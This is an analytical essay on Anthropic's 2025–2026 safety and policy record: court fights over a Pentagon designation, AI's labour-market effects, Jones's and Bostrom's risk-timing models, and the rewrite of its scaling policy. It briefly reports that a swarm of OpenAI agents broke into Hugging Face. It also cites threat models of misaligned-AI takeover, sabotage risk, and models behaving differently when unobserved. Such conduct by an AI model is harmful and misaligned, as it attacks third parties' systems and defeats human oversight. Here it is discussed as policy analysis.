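Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026),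 an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This creates a problem for any careful developer, because a company needs some continuing control over its model to enforce limits on how a government uses it, and the court accepted that control as grounds for excluding the company. The government's concern has some basis, since an army can't easily depend on software that a supplier might change or withdraw during a war. But punishing a supplier across the government goes much further than declining to renew its contract.

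### Did refusing change anything?

On May 1, about nine weeks after the designation, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Some of those contracts may contain limits that the announcement didn't mention. Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the military of frontier AI for long. It is harder to tell whether the refusal prevented or delayed either of the two uses, because both would probably be secret.

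Refusing still had some value. It kept Anthropic from taking part in uses it considered wrong and made a private contract dispute public. It also led to a ruling that the government can't use a designation to punish a company for its speech, though further appeals may overturn that ruling. And it showed that Anthropic would accept a large financial loss to keep a restriction, as it had when it held back the first Claude.

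The government also didn't want to give up Anthropic entirely. Fudan University's researchers cite reports that the National Security Agency kept using Mythos, and that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the agency use it and design offensive cyber operations. A company whose model others can't match probably has more bargaining power than a company the government can replace, which is an argument for staying at the frontier. But the episode also shows how narrow Anthropic's restrictions were. The Fudan researchers object that the restrictions mainly protect Americans and don't cover most foreign military and intelligence uses. This is a fair criticism of a company that says its mission is for all of humanity, though Anthropic's view that democracies need a military lead explains why it would help the agency.

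The government has other means of pressure too. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic first responded by withdrawing both models from every customer.

A developer's refusal, like a pause by one company, works only while no rival can do the job. A law against bulk surveillance would bind the government whichever company it hired. For domestic government use of AI, Amodei's legal proposals therefore offer more protection than his company's contract terms, provided that Congress passes them and the courts can tell when an agency breaks them.

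## From 2025: job losses, growth and the cost of waiting

Economic disruption from AI is harder to forbid by law than government use of AI for surveillance, because it could come from millions of lawful decisions by employers who find that AI does a task more cheaply than a person. The harm depends heavily on how fast employers make those decisions.

Suppose AI halves the number of workers an occupation needs. If its workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers, employers can make the cut in 20 years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire. Young people have to find other careers, but they can see the change coming. If the cut takes five years, only an eighth of the workers retire, and another three-eighths have to leave in mid-career. If AI is shrinking similar occupations at the same time, these workers' skills may not be worth much elsewhere.

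### A forecast with a deadline

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on May 28, 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (May 2026 to May 2030). He said only that this could happen, so a mild outcome in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong. He also worried about the effect on democracy, which he thinks is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

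Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* how Amodei's emphasis has shifted since then. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that people whose jobs were 90% automated would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he returned to the darker view, writing that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

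### Jobs and hiring up to 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

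Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group was 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than work alongside it.

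Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. It is also larger in their sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

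These young workers are an imperfect stand-in for the entry-level white-collar jobs in Amodei's forecast. For their number to fall to half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to shrink more than four times as fast as it did up to June 2026.

Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though he too noted weaker hiring of young people. Hiring can weaken in an occupation without raising its unemployment figure, because official statistics sort unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

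Layoff announcements are weaker evidence than either. Employers cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to figures in the Miami Herald. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than falling sales. The figures also exclude companies that leave vacancies unfilled instead of laying people off. American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, so even if AI caused all 55,000 layoffs, they were well under 1% of the year's total.

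### Would slower model development save jobs?

Employers are still far from using everything existing models can do. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), only a quarter of American businesses used AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

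Even if developers stopped training new models tomorrow, employers could keep finding uses for the current ones for years. Delaying frontier development by a few months would therefore do little to help a graduate looking for work now.

Slower development is a better defense against the extreme version of Amodei's forecast than against the hiring slump of 2025 and 2026. McCrory points out that no occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and the remaining tasks keep people employed. Amodei's argument about the last 10% of a job also depends on those remaining tasks, and on customers wanting much more of the product. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady if customers buy ten times as much, but halves if they buy only five times as much. Once a model can do the last 10% as well, extra demand no longer protects the job. Slower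 development could postpone that point. It could also delay more capable agents, which may be easier for companies to adopt.

### What developers propose

In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) matches its proposals to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers; training grants |
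| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job; rules and incentives that slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps including a basic income or a public wealth fund, paid for by new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

Anthropic is least sure about the last row and doesn't yet advocate specific policies for it. In every case it wants better measurement, including mandatory reports from AI developers on how customers use their models and a government unit to watch for early signs of trouble. It also wants states to modernize their unemployment systems, many of which were overwhelmed during the pandemic.

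When someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference for a limited time. American evidence suggests that it gets people back to work and may pay for itself, but Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Retention credits can save jobs in a downturn, though they can also prop up unproductive firms. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposal appears in an Anthropic collection of policy ideas, would remove a bias in the tax code, which lets companies deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but restricts deductions for training workers.

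Retraining helps, but not much. A review published by Anthropic, covering 56 randomized American studies, found that offering someone a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points. Those programs also trained people when most other occupations weren't shrinking.

The framework has two weaknesses that Anthropic partly concedes. First, unemployment is a poor warning sign of the harm seen so far, which has mostly affected hiring, so governments would have to act on the other signals Anthropic lists, such as wages and labor force participation. Second, policies that tie income to having a job suit a temporary shock but could make a permanent one worse, and a government may not know for years which kind it faces.

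Anthropic supports slowing the spread of AI through the economy if unemployment reaches about 10%, provided the rules cover everyone, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". This policy would act directly on employers' use of AI, which seems to set the current pace. But 10% unemployment is late to start, particularly if legislators take a year or more to pass the rules.

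Anthropic committed $350 million to economic research and an early-career fellowship program alongside Amodei's June essay on policy, which also called for binding safety tests. The commitment is less than 0.5% of what the company raised from investors in November. In 2025 Amodei had suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. At that rate, raising $1 trillion in a year would require about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly the annual output of the whole American economy, though Axios thought such a tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars.

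OpenAI's Sam Altman has favored taxing ownership. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and that landowners pay a similar tax. The proceeds would be shared among all adult citizens, so people would benefit from AI's growth whether or not they lost their jobs. Altman has also been more optimistic than Amodei about work. He argued in 2024 that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. That is true, but electric light took decades to replace gas lamps, and AI may replace workers faster.

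### What delay postpones

Slowing AI also delays its potential benefits, most obviously in medicine. If a developer delays a useful model by six months, a cure may arrive about six months later. Amodei wants to recover some of this time by speeding up drug approval, which typically takes seven to eight years in the United States or Europe. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of clinical trials once these methods work. Cutting one year from approval would more than offset a six-month delay in building the model. A government can therefore slow frontier AI and still speed up medicine, up to the point where new cures depend on much better models.

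Beyond that point, people have to weigh faster growth and longer lives against a greater chance of catastrophe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a simple way to do this. Suppose that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but that each year of using it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

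Here c is consumption, u(c) is the well-being (utility) a person gets from it, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they each consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, which is above v, so society should go ahead. At a 2% risk, g/δ falls to 5, which is below v, and society should stop at once.

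How long to continue depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer, and therefore on the curvature of utility, written γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption counted as 1, so it is 6 now and can never exceed 7. v then reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes four and a half years and brings a 4% risk.

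Jones then considers a single gamble, in which society either adopts the AI and faces the whole risk at once, or never adopts it. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
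| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth is worth little when γ is 2, so it justifies only a 7.1% risk. Raising utility from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver half of that benefit anyway, which leaves one in fourteen. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the table, AI halves the annual death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

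*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when curvature is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. Economists usually assume values above 1, and Jones finds the results for lower values unappealing. To justify a substantial risk of extinction, a developer therefore needs good reason to think that AI would make lives much longer, not just raise incomes.

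Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would consider extinction much worse. In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones turned to the cost of making AI safer. His earlier figures already suggest that safer AI would be worth a lot. In those figures, a life is worth about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of consumption.

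### How long should people wait for superintelligence?

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 racing model, adds the option of waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and aging.

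He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it immediately had a probability x of killing everyone, the launch would still raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

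Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research is reducing the risk, it may be better to wait for

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). A result below zero means launching at once. Some of Bostrom's results are:

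| Annual reduction in risk | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only while research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. If research reduces the risk of killing everyone by 10% a year, the best plan in this model is to launch once that risk has fallen to about 19%. Discounting future years generally lengthens the wait when life after the launch is no better than before, but a large improvement in quality of life shortens it.

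Bostrom also expects safety research to go faster once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favors moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A leading developer could use its lead to pause without a new regulator, until a rival caught up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. He also warns that an early or badly designed pause could discredit later ones, or drive the work into secret and military programs.

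The models are more favorable to a short delay than Bostrom's 97% suggests. In Jones's model, reaching 10% growth half a year later leaves people about 4% poorer at every later date. If a year of life is worth at least six years of consumption, this loss is no worse than a 0.7-point increase in the risk of extinction. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about 1.2 points. If the risk starts at 10%, research that halves it every year would remove about 3 points in six months, easily enough to justify the delay in both models. Research that cuts the risk by only a tenth each year would remove half a point, which is too little in either model. The case for pacing therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can reduce the risk during the delay.

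### Whose interests count?

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction is then bad because about eight billion people die, and not also because later generations are never born. Including future people could justify much longer delays, as he argued in 2003. He says the 2026 paper leaves out important considerations and doesn't by itself support any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

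Besides long lives for themselves, many people alive today want their grandchildren to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that young people also want their grandparents to live, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. That is reasonable for families, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. His model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the AI.

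People alive today also have conflicting interests. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. Jones's model also implies that poor people should accept more risk for higher living standards. But both arguments assume that the benefits would reach these people. If AI took their jobs and governments didn't share the gains, they could be the last to get the new treatments.

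A better ownership or tax system could fix that problem, but it wouldn't let people refuse the risk the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. A developer that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who would rather live out a normal life than accept a one-in-five chance of dying at once.

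## January to June 2026: Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on January 26, 2026, Dario Amodei argued that for the most part society can't choose to wait, whereas Jones and Bostrom treat waiting as a choice it can make. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. But Amodei ruled out one remedy almost entirely, calling the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

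He argued that developers can make powerful AI by combining enough data with enough computing power, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. Authoritarian states would carry on even if democracies slowed down, because the technology is worth so much and nobody could enforce an agreement. With trillions of dollars a year at stake, American policymakers had largely rejected even modest measures. He saw room only for a "slight moderation", in which democracies would use the lead they gained from export controls to build more carefully and would hold their own companies to common rules.

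This reasoning is much stronger for one company than for many. A single developer can't stop AI development by abstaining from it, but whether companies or states could slow down together depends on politics, which can change quickly.

### Two critics of the essay

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that AI poses massive risks and that governments lacked the will to slow it. But he thought the United States and China could verify and enforce a deal if they wanted one. He thought most such deals would be harder to police than the simplest arms control treaties, but that some would be easy, such as one requiring each side to destroy a large fraction of its AI chips. He wanted Amodei to distinguish what a reasonable government should do from what Amodei expected governments to do.

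Greenblatt also doubted that a short lead would add much safety. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%, and thought it would still be perhaps 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead. Only a lead of two or three years, used well, would make it substantially lower. He also thought that once AI systems do most AI research, progress might be so fast that cutting the computing power behind it by a factor of five or ten would gain little time. The percentages are one researcher's judgment, but the last point is a serious problem for any plan to wait until the danger is easier to see before slowing down.

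Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, shared Amodei's support for export controls but not his adversarial framing. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the ending of Amodei's essay was that Amodei didn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed. A government can prepare to monitor data centers without deciding to restrict them, so doubts about whether a slowdown is possible now are a weak reason not to prepare.

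Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic had said that until it had good evidence otherwise, it should act as though AI might be impossible to make safe. Amodei now wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 2023 statement was about Anthropic's own conduct and Amodei was mainly discussing what governments should require. But four weeks later, Anthropic changed its own rules too.

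### What the old policy required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had required the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but it included an exception. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) call this an "escape clause" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version was broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

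Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said the old one had pushed staff to build better safeguards and encouraged rivals to adopt similar frameworks. But it acknowledged that the thresholds had not produced the agreement about danger it had hoped for. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the question, because more powerful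 models were available by the time the trials ended.

The safeguards planned for later thresholds might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, whose highest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

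It was already becoming hard for Anthropic to rule out that its models had reached one threshold. Under the company's 2025 version, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had separately promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, so outsiders still got much of the analysis, but the company no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

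### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. It also recommends that developers guard against their own insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish what it finds. It could do all of this and still fall short of its own recommendation.

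Anthropic publishes its concrete goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. By April 2 it had met two, including the launch of the security research projects. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones, which was necessary because launching a project is much easier than making a model secure.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every public model and internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and Anthropic must explain in it why the benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic may argue that its models add little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, must both approve the report.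 Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

The report needs outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automating research, and Anthropic has removed information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees everything except what the law requires the company to withhold, and publishes an assessment. The review is well designed, but in February none of Anthropic's models required it.

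### What Anthropic promises to do about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to pause. It covers three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
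| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

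Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a large lead or when all its rivals are careful, the cases in which delay hurts it least. None of these commitments covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

The promise also depends on knowing what competitors are about to build. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation applies. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing had the same weakness.

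By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times:

- Version 3.1 (April 2) made explicit that Anthropic could pause in other circumstances too, and would "strongly consider" it.
- Version 3.2 (April 29) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May 26) redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise such a project would otherwise need.
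- Version 3.4 (July 8) narrowed the circle of employees who see the full Risk Report. Anthropic must show it to at least 200 people, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automating research, which Anthropic admits has been difficult to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, they make a ninefold gain. At double the speed, they would make two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

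This part of the threshold isn't met if progress would have slowed without AI but stays at ninefold because of it. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. That is a sensible definition of recursive self-improvement, but it is a late trigger for precautions, and most of the promises in Appendix A begin to apply only at this threshold.

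### The charge of a broken promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training at the company wouldn't help anyone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also defended the change. Anthropic argued, in part, that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

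Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it thought would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause instead of pausing, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and report more openly. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also pointed out that the company kept all its existing safeguards.

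They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading developer would be costly, so it would be a credible warning and might move governments to act. A report in which the developer admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

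The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is largely fair. It didn't violate the policy's terms, which allowed revisions and made an exception in case rivals were careless. But the company had publicly described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people took that as binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't correct them. It then withdrew the commitment before any model had tested it. Anthropic can rewrite Appendix A too, so this history matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on it.

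Anthropic could also have promised a pause of fixed length, such as 60 days, rather than an open-ended pause or none. This would have kept some of a pause's value as a warning without letting rivals get far ahead. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, including minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval before any release above a set level of capability.

### A rival releases a dangerous model first

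OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks that let some safeguards depend on what competitors do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. It recommends some protections for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

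Suppose a developer's new model can help an expert team design a new biological weapon. The model's safeguards stop beginners but probably not experts, and better safeguards would take six months to build. A rival has already released a similar model with almost no safeguards.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to wait the six months or invoke the escape clause and lobby for regulation. Under version 3.0, it could release the model with its existing biological safeguards, provided it extended them to cover the most likely routes to new weapons. It would have to publish its risk assessment, and its board and trust would have to approve if it relied heavily on the comparison with the rival. Appendix A wouldn't require a delay. OpenAI could release the model with reduced safeguards if it met its four conditions. Google DeepMind could decide that protections its rival lacks would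 do little good, and its framework sets no comparable conditions for that decision.

All three could therefore go ahead. They differ mainly in how far their safeguards could fall. Anthropic's have a fixed minimum, while OpenAI's minimum depends partly on the rival's safeguards, so the weaker those are, the less OpenAI has to do to stay ahead. OpenAI's test of overall risk limits this, but a model already available to attackers makes the test easier to pass. If the rival had strong safeguards, OpenAI's exception wouldn't apply. Anthropic would have to try to match any of those safeguards that it could adopt at similar cost, but it still wouldn't have to delay unless its model had also crossed the threshold for automating research.

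### Claude Mythos Preview

The next important test of Anthropic's restraint came in the spring of 2026, from a danger its policy didn't list. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. In a summary published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

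Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to the model, so that those responsible for important software could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Such a head start can do lasting good even if a rival catches up within months, because the flaws stay fixed. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else in the meantime, though it could keep using the model itself.

Nothing in the RSP required this. The 2025 policy had listed cyberattacks as a danger to keep assessing, without a formal threshold, and Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 no longer listed them. They guessed that Anthropic had come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Amodei later wrote that the company had learned from its own policies that, with a rigid list, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

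Mythos supports that view, and it also shows that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But a company can lift a restriction it chose for itself whenever it likes, and its rivals don't have to adopt the same one. Amodei saw Mythos as the most striking evidence that the risks had arrived, and he concluded that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough.

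### The June proposal for mandatory tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory tests and a government power to block or reverse a release, both modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that blames a collective action problem for its own limits should push harder for regulation, and the proposal largely answers that criticism.

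The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have to give an independent evaluator their unredacted reports and access to their most capable models, and the evaluator would publish its own view of the risk. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

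A government agency could seek fines, bar a company from deploying more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse. The agency might have to go to court for each penalty, or might be able to act only on specified violations, such as missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

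OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's proposal "a sharply different answer" because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a deployment. It also notes that most of the machinery OpenAI's plan depends on doesn't exist yet. The same is true of Anthropic's plan, and the company acknowledges that independent evaluation is still immature.

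The framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A new type of airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would mainly review regular risk reports, and the agency would step in after finding a violation. A company could therefore release a model before any outsider had cleared it. The agency also couldn't stop a training run, which is a significant gap if the main danger comes from a company using an unreleased model to build the next one.

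If the agency could act only on specified violations, it would also depend on evaluators being able to tell when a risk is significant. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February partly because its tests often couldn't establish this. Evaluators using the same tests could be just as uncertain, and under the framework an uncertain finding wouldn't be enough to block a release. A stricter law would require developers to show that their models are safe, as Anthropic recommends for the industry in its RSP.

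## Summer 2026: AI that speeds up AI research, and agents that attacked outside systems

In September, three months after Anthropic published its framework, Amodei argued that developers also had to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

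### A loop that leaves less time for safety

A developer has its best model write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. That work improves the next model, which then does the same work better. Suppose each generation normally takes a year, so safety researchers have three years to prepare for the third. If each generation instead cuts the wait for the next by a third, the gaps are 12, 8 and a little over 5 months, and the third arrives after about 25 months. The gaps can't shrink forever, because training still needs chips, electricity and time, but the safety researchers have already lost almost a year of preparation.

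AI can speed up safety research too, so the danger depends on whether it speeds up safety research or capabilities research more. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep pace with AI's abilities. One reason to share that doubt is that agents do best when a computer can score their results. A program can grade a model's mathematics in minutes, but no existing test can confirm that a model will behave well when no one is watching.

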